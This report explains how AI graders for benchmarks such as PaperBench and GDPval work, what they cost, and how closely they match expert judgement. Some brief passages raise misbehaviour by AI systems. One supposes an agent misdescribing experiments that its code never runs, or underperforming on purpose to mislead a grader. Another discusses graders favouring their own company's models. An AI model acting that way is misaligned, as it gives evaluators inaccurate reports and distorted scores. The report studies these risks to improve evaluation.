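PaperBench's AI grader is called SimpleJudge. It is a set of prompts and file-handling code around an ordinary language model, in most cases OpenAI's o3-mini. It grades each leaf criterion separately, in these steps:

1. **Filter the files.** For Code Development and Execution criteria, the software keeps source code, documentation and settings files. For Result Match criteria, it keeps documentation and any text files likely to contain tables of results, provided that they changed after the test run began.
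2. **Choose what to read.** If the remaining files fit into the amount of text the model can process at once, the model gets all of them. If not, it sees a list of the filenames and ranks them by relevance to the criterion. The software then adds up to ten files, starting with the most relevant, until the space runs out.
3. **Assemble the prompt.** The model receives the paper, the clarifications from its authors, the criterion, some of the criteria that come before it in the rubric, and the chosen files. It also receives the run script and, where relevant, the log of the run.
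4. **Give a verdict.** The model first describes what a correct solution would look like. It then compares this with what it finds in the files, and finally decides whether the criterion passes or fails and explains why.
5. **Record the verdict.** A second model, GPT-4o, converts the answer into a score of 1 or 0 and a short explanation, and notes whether the answer contained a valid score at all.

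Once every leaf criterion has a score, the software calculates the weighted averages up the tree, as it would with a human grader's scores.

SimpleJudge reads the code but never runs it. To check the criterion about rescaling a reward, for example, it would pick out likely files in a large repository by their names, then read them to find the calculation.

This procedure can miss things that a person would catch. The model ranks files by their names and locations, so if an agent put the reward calculation in a file called misc.py, the grader might never open it. The software also doesn't keep plots saved as images, so an agent that saved its results only as a chart could fail a Result Match criterion that a human grader would pass.

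Grading the criteria one at a time makes each decision simpler, but SimpleJudge receives the whole paper again for every criterion, whereas a human expert reads it once and remembers it.

### What SimpleJudge costs

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the *token*, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. They charge separate rates for the input a model reads and the output it writes. SimpleJudge uses about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens per submission. Starace and colleagues estimate that this costs $66 with o3-mini.

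For a paper with the average 416 leaf criteria, grading each criterion takes about 120,000 input tokens and 4,800 output tokens, and costs about 16 cents. Most of the tokens are input because the grader reads the same material repeatedly.

SimpleJudge costs $66, while the researchers assume a human grader would take 12 hours and cost $1,200, about 18 times as much. If the expert took 20 hours, the human grader would cost 30 times as much as SimpleJudge, and at 40 hours about 60 times as much.

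The saving also depends on the model behind the grader:

| Model used in SimpleJudge | Cost per submission | How many times cheaper than $1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 150 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 18 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 10 |
| o1 | $830 | 1.4 |

With o1, the AI grader costs more than two-thirds as much as the assumed human. The researchers chose o3-mini because it graded nearly as accurately as o1 for less than a tenth of the price. All these costs use prices from March 2025. At other prices, and with the same number of tokens, the cost per submission would be:

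**cost = 50 × input price + 2 × output price**

A hypothetical model that charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens would cost $300 per submission, so moving to a stronger grader could cancel much of the saving.

For a full test of one model, with three attempts at each of the 20 papers, SimpleJudge costs:

**20 papers × 3 attempts × $66 = $3,960**

Human grading would cost $72,000 on the researchers' assumptions. Running the AI agent for 60 attempts would cost another $24,000, based on about $400 for each 12-hour attempt by OpenAI's o1. Grading would therefore make up 75% of the total cost with human graders, compared with 14% with the AI grader SimpleJudge.

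PaperBench Code-Dev, the version that checks only the code, costs about $10 per submission to grade. That is 85% less than the full version, although Code-Dev has only 56% fewer criteria. The cost per criterion falls from about 16 cents to 5, presumably because grading the other two types of criterion requires logs and result files, which can be long.

Starace and colleagues also tested a grader that, below a certain level of the tree, merges all the criteria in a branch and gives the branch one score between 0 and 1. On one submission, this cut the cost to a tenth and made the grading only slightly worse. If the saving held for every paper, grading would cost less than $7 per submission. But the researchers call the results preliminary and saw the method work badly in some cases.

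SimpleJudge replaces the people who apply the rubrics, but experts still had to write them, which took many tens of hours per paper. Neither the $66 nor the $7 figure includes that time.

### GDPval's AI grader

GDPval's AI grader makes the same pairwise comparisons as the professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues describe it as an experimental model based on GPT-5 and trained to make comparisons in the style of industry professionals.

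GDPval's grader works inside a *container*, an isolated computing environment where it can run Python programs. SimpleJudge, by contrast, only reads the text it is given. The container has software for Office documents, PDFs, 3D designs, sound and video. To grade a spreadsheet, for example, the grader could open the file with a short program, inspect the formulas and convert the sheets to images to see how they look.

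Twelve of the 220 public tasks, or about 5%, are marked as ungradable because of four limitations:

- **Internet access:** the grader can't go online. It can't grade a task that involves finding and downloading music, for instance.
- **Programming languages:** it can run only Python. This rules out three software development tasks that need other languages and extra downloads to test properly.
- **Fonts:** it lacks some of the fonts that people used in their deliverables, so certain documents look different from how they would on an ordinary computer.
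- **Sound:** it has limited ability to transcribe speech, and it struggles with sounds other than voices.

These limitations come more from the grader's tools than from its judgement, and a better-equipped container could remove some of them. The missing fonts could also bias the results. Patwardhan and colleagues mention the problem in connection with human deliverables, so a grader may prefer the AI's version just because the human's document displays badly.

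OpenAI offers the grader through a public website but hasn't said what it costs to run. A human verdict costs an estimated $86, so even an expensive AI grader would probably save money. The grader agrees with experts less often than experts agree with one another, though. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts and still recommend human comparison.

### Rubrics written by experts and applied by AI

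In PaperBench, experts decide what to look for and a model checks whether it is there, a division of work that has become common. OpenAI's HealthBench takes the same approach. Doctors wrote the rubrics for judging a model's replies in 5,000 conversations about health, and GPT-4.1 applies them, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If a doctor applied the rubrics instead, at a hypothetical five minutes per conversation, grading one model would take about 417 hours.

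Gemini 3 Flash, set to a low level of reasoning, grades the company's version of APEX-Agents, the benchmark of law, banking and consulting tasks. It receives the agent's final answer and a record of which files the agent changed. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Each model attempts 452 tasks three times, and the rubrics average about four criteria, so the grader must check roughly 5,500 criteria per model. A fast, inexpensive grader is a reasonable choice because many of the criteria are narrow and some answers are a single number.

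Legal documents take more checking. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, has a benchmark of 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law, with 44 to 90 criteria per task. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, three models from different companies grade every criterion. With a median of 55 criteria per task, they produce about 20,000 verdicts for each model tested. A lawyer checking every criterion once, at a hypothetical two minutes each, would need 220 hours.

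This benchmark also checks for invented facts. One AI judge lists statements in the deliverable that appear to have no basis in the case documents, and a second reviews each one and can dismiss it. If any serious invention is not dismissed, the task scores zero regardless of its rubric score. The check came out of studies by Harvey in which human experts often chose between two thorough answers by looking at whether they contained invented facts. The experts' preferences shaped the scoring rules, so the company doesn't need to ask them again about every new model.

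The check doesn't cover whether a memo states the law correctly. A memo that cites the wrong statute could pass the check if it describes the client's documents accurately, although one of the rubric's criteria may catch the mistake.

AA-Briefcase simulates business projects lasting several weeks. Its agents work from thousands of source files, but the AI judge that applies the rubric receives only the task instructions, the criterion and the submitted work, so it can't check citations against their sources. Its instructions are to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, and not to fail an item because it can't open the source. This makes grading much cheaper, but a convincing citation to a document that doesn't support the claim could pass. A careful human grader with access to the files might notice the mismatch.

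### GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, uses AI graders to compare one AI model's work with another's, whereas OpenAI's grader compares AI work with human work.

The judges have changed several times. In the first version, Gemini 3 Pro made all the comparisons, according to the article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. A panel of three models replaced it in June 2026 to reduce the influence of any single model's habits, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

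In version 2.1, each model does every task once. The software picks two submissions for the same task and labels them A and B at random. It converts documents and spreadsheets into both text and images, then gives them to a judge along with the request and the reference files. The judge decides which submission better meets the request.

The panel consists of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, but only one of them judges each comparison. This costs about a third as much as asking all three, but only the many other comparisons can then offset an odd verdict. Tasks with sound or video always go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which can process both directly. OpenAI's grader had trouble with such tasks in 2025.

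Artificial Analysis further reduces the grading work by choosing its comparisons carefully. Comparing every pair of the 15 highest-ranked models on all 220 tasks would take 23,100 verdicts (105 pairs on each task), or 23,100 hours of expert time at an hour each. GDPval-AA instead starts with a balanced sample of comparisons to get rough ratings, then concentrates on models with similar ratings, where the outcome is harder to predict and each verdict provides more information.

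The resulting ratings are still approximate. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points and Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1,857. Each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the order of the two is uncertain. The page lists the cost per task of running the model being tested, but not the cost of the judges.

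The company's methodology gives the AI graders in use in November 2026:

| Benchmark | What the AI grader decides | Models used as graders |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Which of two deliverables is better | One of three per comparison: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Whether each criterion passes | One of three per criterion: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
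| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Which of two deliverables has better analysis or presentation | One of three per comparison: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | Whether each criterion passes | All three: GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| APEX-Agents-AA | Whether each criterion passes | Gemini 3 Flash |
| HealthBench | How well a reply meets the rubric | GPT-4.1 |
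| HealthBench Professional | How well a reply meets the rubric | GPT-5.4 |

HealthBench's grader is much older than the others, perhaps because keeping the same grader makes it easier to compare new scores with old ones. Replacing a grader can mean regrading old work. At $66 per submission, regrading all 646 PaperBench runs would cost about $43,000, which is far less than experts would charge but still enough to discourage frequent changes.

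Published costs for AI graders are rare. According to the RAND report on AI graders, its best one took several orders of magnitude less time and money than a small group of non-expert human graders. PaperBench's factor of 18 looks modest by comparison, but its grader, SimpleJudge, has an unusually large amount to read, and the estimate of the human cost is low.

### The Remote Labor Index still uses people

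In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues rejected AI grading for the Remote Labor Index as "not currently feasible", arguing that judging a freelance project is itself demanding work for an AI agent. A grader may have to learn about an unfamiliar kind of product, operate complicated software, and study a mix of drawings, videos and 3D models at length. A language model that only read the files as text would miss most of what a client cares about.

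The index's researchers tested the idea again in 2026. The Decoder reports that AI judges ranked the new agents in the right order but gave them scores two to three times too high. The Center for AI Safety therefore kept human evaluators for every deliverable in its July results. The 2025 position still held for judging whether a client would accept the work, but less clearly for judging which agent is better.

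Lack of access to software is probably a smaller obstacle for AI graders than it was, since agents can now use professional programs. If an AI grader can open a 3D model but still accepts a badly made ring, the remaining problem is its judgement.

Automating grading would also help the Remote Labor Index less than PaperBench or GDPval, because human grading at the 2025 pace costs only about $2,900 per agent, and running the agent can now cost far more. Even a free AI grader would save only a small part of the total, though researchers would no longer have to wait for human verdicts.

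## How well AI graders match experts, and how much expert time they still need

OpenAI's AI grader for GDPval agrees with professionals 65.7% of the time, and professionals agree with one another 70.8% of the time. This 5.1-point gap is hard to interpret because a grader that never opened a file could have agreed with professionals about as often as the AI grader did. Tests of other AI graders are also hard to interpret, mostly because the tests are small. All of these tests required people to grade work by hand first.

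### How GDPval measures agreement

Patwardhan and colleagues turn each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader prefers the AI deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human one, and 0.5 for a tie. If *H* is an expert's number and *A* is the AI grader's, their agreement on that deliverable is:

**agreement = 1 − |H − A|**

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. Identical verdicts score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie paired with a preference scores 0.5. The researchers average these scores across the verdicts on each deliverable, then across deliverables. To measure agreement between experts, they replace *A* with a second expert's verdict on the same deliverable.

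The percentages are harder to interpret because they include half-points for cases where only one of two experts calls a tie. An average of 70.8% could mean that two experts gave the same verdict 70.8% of the time and opposite verdicts otherwise, or that they gave the same verdict only 41.6% of the time and one of them called a tie in every other case.

The 65.7% agreement is an average over three runs of the AI grader. It excludes the 12 tasks the grader couldn't reliably handle and any deliverable for which the grader hit a system error or gave no valid score. Agreement over all 220 tasks would probably be lower.

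### What a constant verdict would score

A grader that answered "tie" every time would never be more than half a point away from an expert, so it would score at least 50%. If experts call a share *t* of the comparisons ties, its agreement with them is:

**agreement = 0.5 + 0.5 × t**

Always choosing the human deliverable would have worked even better in 2025, when the human usually won. Suppose experts prefer the human deliverable in 60% of comparisons, prefer the AI's in 30% and call 10% ties. These proportions are invented, but they are realistic for the time, since the four OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 had an average win rate of 29%. The first three rows of this table use them, and the last two are GDPval's real results:

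| Grader | Agreement with an expert |
|---|---|
| Always answers "tie" | 55% |
| Picks verdicts at random in the experts' proportions | 55% |
| Always prefers the human deliverable | 65% |
| OpenAI's AI grader | 65.7% |
| Another expert | 70.8% |

Always preferring the human deliverable can nearly match the AI grader's 65.7% agreement. That rule would be useless for testing models because every model would get a win rate of zero. The AI grader may still be useful, but the agreement figure alone can't show whether it can tell good work from bad.

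A fairer comparison subtracts the agreement that random verdicts would produce. With chance agreement at 55%, the experts' agreement is (70.8 − 55) / (100 − 55), or 35%, of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The AI grader's is 24% of the way, about two-thirds as far. The exact figures depend on the real share of ties. This kind of measure, called a weighted kappa, is meant for verdicts on an ordered scale, although Patwardhan and colleagues write that kappa and similar statistics are less directly applicable to such verdicts.

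A very good AI grader could agree with individual experts more than 70.8% of the time, the rate at which experts agreed with one another. Suppose two of three experts prefer the human deliverable and the third prefers the AI's. Only one of the three possible pairs of experts agrees, but a grader that sides with the majority agrees with two of the three experts. OpenAI's grader agreed with experts less often than another expert did.

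### Graders and their own relatives

The AI grader, which is based on GPT-5, matched experts less well when it judged work by capable OpenAI models. Its agreement with experts came closest to experts' agreement with each other when it judged work by other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier research in which language models often favoured their own answers.

Part of the drop occurs simply because models have improved. Good AI work is harder to distinguish from human work and wins more often, so agreement falls for human graders too. But that should affect strong models from every company equally, so favouritism remains a reasonable explanation for the difference.

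GDPval's agreement measure ignores the direction of a disagreement, so it can't show whether the AI grader's average score for a model is right. Agreement of 65.7% means that the AI grader's score differs from the expert's by 0.343 on average. If the errors go equally in both directions, they cancel out and the model's average score is right. If they all raise the model's score, its average is 34 percentage points too high. To distinguish these cases, a tester would need to average the AI grader's score minus the expert's (*A* − *H*), keeping the sign, separately for each model.

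Newer evidence on favouritism is more reassuring. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) had three small models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, grade the same answers by a larger model from each company. All three graders ranked the larger models in the same order overall, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, so OpenAI's grader ranked a competitor above OpenAI's own GPT-5.4. On individual questions, the graders ranked the three answers identically only 35% of the time. Because this test compares AI graders with one another, it could miss a mistake that all three share.

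### JudgeEval: testing PaperBench's grader

Starace and colleagues built a separate test, JudgeEval, to measure how well AI graders apply PaperBench's rubrics. They used partial replications of five machine-learning papers, some of them modified versions of the original authors' code. Four of the papers came from the benchmark and one from a set reserved for development. People graded every leaf criterion by hand, and the team counted an AI grader's verdict as correct if it matched the human one.

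The main result is an *F1 score*, which combines two kinds of accuracy. *Precision* is the share of the criteria passed by the AI grader that the expert also passed. *Recall* is the share of the criteria passed by the expert that the AI grader also passed. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

Suppose an expert marks 40 of 100 criteria as met. An AI grader marks 45 as met, including 35 of the expert's 40. The grader's precision is 35/45, or 0.78, its recall is 35/40, or 0.88, and its F1 is 0.82.

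SimpleJudge, the AI grader used for PaperBench, scored 0.83 with o3-mini and 0.84 with the much more expensive o1. These are averages over the five papers. The scores varied a lot by type of criterion:

| Grader | All criteria | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
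| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Starace and colleagues conclude that the o3-mini version is a reasonable stand-in for a human grader, though less accurate than an expert. It is very good at checking results but much weaker at checking code, where agents earned nearly all their credit. In one setup, o1 passed 43.3% of Code Development criteria by weight, 4.5% of Execution criteria and no Result Match criteria. The agents' published scores therefore depend mostly on the criteria that the AI grader judges least accurately. PaperBench Code-Dev, the cheaper version of the benchmark, uses only those criteria.

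### What an F1 of 0.83 leaves untested

JudgeEval has no deceptive submissions, since its replications came from researchers who had no reason to mislead a grader. An AI agent might write a convincing description of an experiment that its code doesn't run, or deliberately do worse than it could. Either could fool an expert too, but a suspicious expert can run the code, which SimpleJudge can't do.

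The replications may also have been better than typical agent work, especially those based on the authors' own code. This matters because the same error rate affects good and bad submissions differently. The o3-mini grader gave the wrong verdict on about 17% of criteria. Suppose it wrongly passes 17% of the criteria that should fail and wrongly fails 17% of those that should pass, and that all criteria have equal weight. A submission that deserves 21%, the best agent's average score, would then receive:

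**0.21 × 0.83 + 0.79 × 0.17 = 0.31**

A perfect submission would get only 83%. The real effect on poor submissions is probably smaller, since many of their failures are obvious, such as a missing run script. But a tester can't use an F1 score from one set of submissions to work out how far off the scores will be on another.

JudgeEval also treats the human labels as correct by definition. Starace and colleagues give no figure for how often two experts would agree on a criterion, so it is unknown how many of the AI grader's "errors" a second expert would have agreed with. The grader's output also varies between runs, so its grade on a borderline criterion can change even when the submission stays the same.

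### Business cases: modest correlation, wide acceptance

BusinessCaseBench, a newer benchmark by Patel and colleagues, tests long written answers instead of code. Its 615 questions come from 238 business-school cases and include valuing a luxury carmaker at its public offering and deciding whether a hospital should promote a talented but difficult doctor. A language model turns each instructor's solution into a checklist, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grades answers against it.

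Three people with experience grading business cases checked the AI's rubrics and grading. For each answer, they wrote their own rubric and graded the answer with it before seeing the AI's rubric or score. They then said whether the AI's rubric and grading were acceptable. This order matters because a person who has already seen a score of 85% will find it hard to arrive at 60% independently.

The agreement figures cover ten answers that all three people graded:

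| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation between human and AI scores | 0.54 |
| Human and AI scores within 10 points of each other | 40% |
| Two humans' scores within 10 points of each other | 46.7% |
| AI grading rated acceptable or mainly acceptable | 96% |
| AI score preferred to the person's own, or considered equivalent | 74% |
| Average difference between AI and human scores | AI 6.4 points higher |

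A rank correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same items, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (identical order). A correlation of 0.54 is well above zero, but the AI grader still ranked many answers differently from the humans.

People accepted 96% of the AI's grading, although its scores matched human scores only moderately. Accepting a score is much easier than arriving at it independently. Someone who gave an answer 65% may read the AI's reasons for giving it 80% and decide that another sensible grader could have done the same. The human graders knew how subjective the work was, since their own rubrics differed by 3.6 criteria on average. In the one case where somebody rejected the AI's grading, the human scores ranged from 0% to 100%. The 96% acceptance rate is good evidence that the AI's verdicts were rarely absurd, but testing whether it would reproduce an expert's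 verdict requires the independent scores.

Ten answers are also very few. Three people grading ten answers produce 30 human scores to compare with the AI's, and 30 pairs of human scores to compare with each other. This means 40% is 12 pairs and 46.7% is 14, so the AI grader's apparent closeness to the humans is based on a difference of two pairs. Even if the 30 comparisons were independent, which they aren't, a correlation of 0.54 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.75.

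From these results, Patel and colleagues claim only that the grading is good enough to track relative progress. That seems right for large differences between models. If the AI grader scores every model about six points too high, the error cancels out in a comparison, but human graders would give GPT-5.4 about 81% instead of 87.2%. The AI judges in the Remote Labor Index's 2026 test also ranked agents correctly but scored them too high. BusinessCaseBench's checklists don't penalize invented facts outside their criteria, but a human grader might.

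### Simple graders did better than complicated ones

The RAND report on AI graders offers some evidence on how to improve them. Dev and colleagues tested five methods with five language models on four sets of work that experts had already graded: persuasive essays, two kinds of biology task, and responses to requests for harmful content. They measured the average distance between the AI's score and the expert's as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 5, giving a 3 where the expert gave a 4 is an error of 25%. GDPval's agreement figure is 100% minus this average error, so 65.7% agreement corresponds to an average error of 34.3%.

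The simplest method, which gave the model a single rubric for the whole response, reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the study's baseline AI graders. Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria consistently did worse than simpler approaches. Methods that used software to rewrite the grader's instructions also gave disappointing results, often because they fitted the artificial practice data too closely.

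The apparent conflict with PaperBench, which splits its rubrics into hundreds of criteria, may come from the size of the work being graded. A model can read an essay in one go, but a replication may contain too many files for that, and a narrow criterion helps the grader choose which ones to open. Dev and colleagues also found that going through a list of items may help when the list is long or the model is small. The best method probably depends on the deliverable, and a project can identify it only by testing several against expert grades.

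In a small, preliminary pilot, the best AI grader was in some cases at least as accurate as the study's non-expert human graders. Dev and colleagues recommend using AI graders to replace or supplement non-experts, and urge benchmark developers to check any AI grader against specialists before using it.

### The expert work that remains

That check needs *validation labels*, which are expert verdicts on a sample of work that the AI grader also judges. An expert has to grade the sample without seeing the AI's verdicts, and preferably a second expert grades some of the same work to show how much experts disagree. If a better language model comes out, the project can reuse the labels to compare it with the old grader without more expert grading.

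Expert labels go out of date as the AI-produced work improves. In 2025, when the best model won or tied less than half of its GDPval comparisons, a grader could do well by spotting obvious failures. The newest models win or tie more than 80%, so a grader now has to find subtler faults. High agreement with experts on old, bad deliverables is weak evidence that it can.

Audits catch this kind of change. An expert regularly grades a random selection of recent deliverables and compares the results with the AI's. The time needed depends on how small an error rate the project wants to rule out. The Remote Labor Index's 50 checks could rule out only error rates above about 6%. By the same calculation, ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors. At that project's 11.4 minutes each, 300 checks would take 57 hours. At GDPval's 109 minutes each, they would take 545 hours. The GDPval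 checks would also reveal little about the AI's error rate, because professionals disagree with one another too often to treat a single expert's verdict as correct.

A project can also run several AI graders and send a deliverable to an expert only if their verdicts differ. The time this saves depends on how much disagreement triggers a review. In Patel and colleagues' comparison, the three AI graders gave different rankings on 65% of the 615 questions. Sending all of these to an expert would mean about 400 reviews, so a practical rule would have to ignore small differences. If a polished but wrong deliverable fools every AI grader, no expert sees it, so the project still needs random audits.

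### What validation costs

Validation is cheap compared with grading everything by hand. Suppose one expert grades five PaperBench submissions at the assumed 12 hours each. That takes 60 hours and costs $6,000 at $100 an hour. From then on, each submission that SimpleJudge grades for $66 instead of an expert for $1,200 saves $1,134:

**$6,000 / $1,134 ≈ 5.3**

The project recovers its $6,000 with the sixth AI-graded submission. Running SimpleJudge on the five validation submissions adds $330, which doesn't change that. The table shows how the answer depends on the assumptions:

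| Validation sample | Cost | Saving per later submission | Submissions to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 submissions, 12 hours each | $6,000 | $1,134 | 6 |
| 5 submissions, 20 hours each | $10,000 | $1,934 | 6 |
| 5 submissions, two experts at 12 hours each | $12,000 | $1,134 | 11 |
| 5 submissions, 12 hours each, with o1 as the AI grader | $6,000 | $370 | 17 |
| 50 submissions, 12 hours each | $60,000 | $1,134 | 53 |

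The uncertainty about the 12 hours barely affects the break-even point. If experts take longer, validation costs more, but the AI grader also saves more on each later submission. As long as the AI grader is cheap, it breaks even after slightly more submissions than there are verdicts in the validation sample.

A full PaperBench test of one model has 60 submissions, so experts would spend less time grading a sample of 50 to check an AI grader than grading that whole test themselves. By that comparison, a sample of five is much smaller than it needs to be. This assumes that the project would otherwise have paid experts to grade everything. A team that could never have afforded that saves no expert time by using an AI grader, and has to find 600 hours of it for the sample of 50.

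### Correcting many AI grades with a few expert ones

Validation labels can do more than show whether an AI grader is good enough. A statistical method called *prediction-powered inference* uses them to correct its average score. The AI grades a large set of deliverables, experts grade a small random sample from the same source, and the AI grades that sample too. The difference between the two sets of grades on the sample shows how far off the AI is. The simplest version of the estimate is:

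**estimate = AI average on the large set + (expert average − AI average on the sample)**

Suppose the AI grader accepts 60% of 1,000 deliverables. On a separate sample of 100, it accepts 62% and experts accept 50%. The AI's rate on the sample is 12 points higher than the experts', so experts would accept an estimated 48% of the 1,000 (60 − 12).

If the AI's grades are only loosely related to the experts', this correction can add more random error than it removes. The better version gives the AI's grades a weight *w*:

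**estimate = w × AI average on the large set + (expert average − w × AI average on the sample)**

Setting *w* to 1 gives the simple version, and setting it to 0 leaves only the experts' 50%. A weight of 0.5 gives 30 + (50 − 31), or 49%. The AI's leniency cancels out at any weight because it raises both AI averages equally.

The best weight depends on *r*, the correlation between AI and expert scores. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the experts' scores, which measures how spread out they are, and *a* the standard deviation of the AI's. With unlimited AI grades, the average on the large set has no random error, and all the uncertainty comes from the *n* deliverables in the expert sample. The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its typical random error, is:

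**variance = (s² − 2 × w × r × s × a + w² × a²) / n**

This is smallest when *w* = *r* × *s* / *a*. Putting that weight into the formula leaves:

**variance = s² × (1 − r²) / n**

Experts working alone would have a variance of *s*² / *n*. To reach the same precision with the AI's help, a project needs only 1 − *r*² times as many expert verdicts, so the sample shrinks by a fraction *r*². At a correlation of 0.54 the saving is 0.54², or about 29%. At 0.9 it is 81%. The table shows how many expert verdicts would be as informative as 100 without an AI grader. The last column assumes that the AI's scores are as spread out as the experts':

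| Correlation | Expert verdicts needed, best weight | Expert verdicts needed, weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.54 | 71 | 92 |
| 0.7 | 51 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 20 |

An AI grader has to match experts very closely before it can replace most of their grading. GDPval collected 1,980 expert verdicts per model. If those verdicts were independent, an AI grader whose verdicts had a correlation of 0.54 with the experts' would reduce the number needed for the same precision to about 1,400, and a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to about 380. At an hour per verdict, that would save about 580 and 1,600 hours per model, respectively.

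### When the correction works

The expert sample has to be random and come from the same kind of work as the large set. Experts can't grade only the short or easy deliverables, or only the disputed ones, unless the calculation adjusts for how the deliverables were chosen. The team also has to settle on its AI grader before using the sample. If it adjusts the grader's instructions until the grades match the experts' labels, the grader's errors will be smaller on the sample than elsewhere.

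The savings of 29% and 81% are upper limits, because no project has unlimited AI grades. If the AI grades *N* deliverables in addition to the *n* in the expert sample, the saving is:

**saving = r² × N / (N + n)**

With nine times as many AI-only grades as expert ones, a correlation of 0.9 saves 73%. The formula also treats deliverables as independent, but three attempts at the same paper tend to share difficulties, so 60 submissions on 20 papers contain less information than 60 on different papers. Another reason the 29% is only illustrative is that the formula needs an ordinary correlation between scores, while Patel and colleagues' 0.54 is a rank correlation from ten answers.

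Disagreement among experts also limits the saving. If each expert's score is a shared standard plus that person's own random error, even a perfect AI grader can't predict the random part. The largest possible *r*² is then the correlation between two experts' scores. If that correlation is 0.4, no AI grader can save more than 40% of the verdicts. Averaging several experts' scores for each deliverable raises the limit, but takes more of their time.

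The method corrects an average, not the individual grades. It can estimate that experts would accept 48% of a model's work, but it doesn't show which deliverables the AI graded wrongly, so it doesn't help a company decide whether to send a particular report to a client.

A correction for one model may also be wrong for another. If GDPval's grader favors OpenAI's models, a single correction for all models would leave OpenAI's scores too high and the others too low. In that case, experts would need to grade a sample of each model's work, so their hours would still grow with every model tested, though more slowly than if they graded everything.
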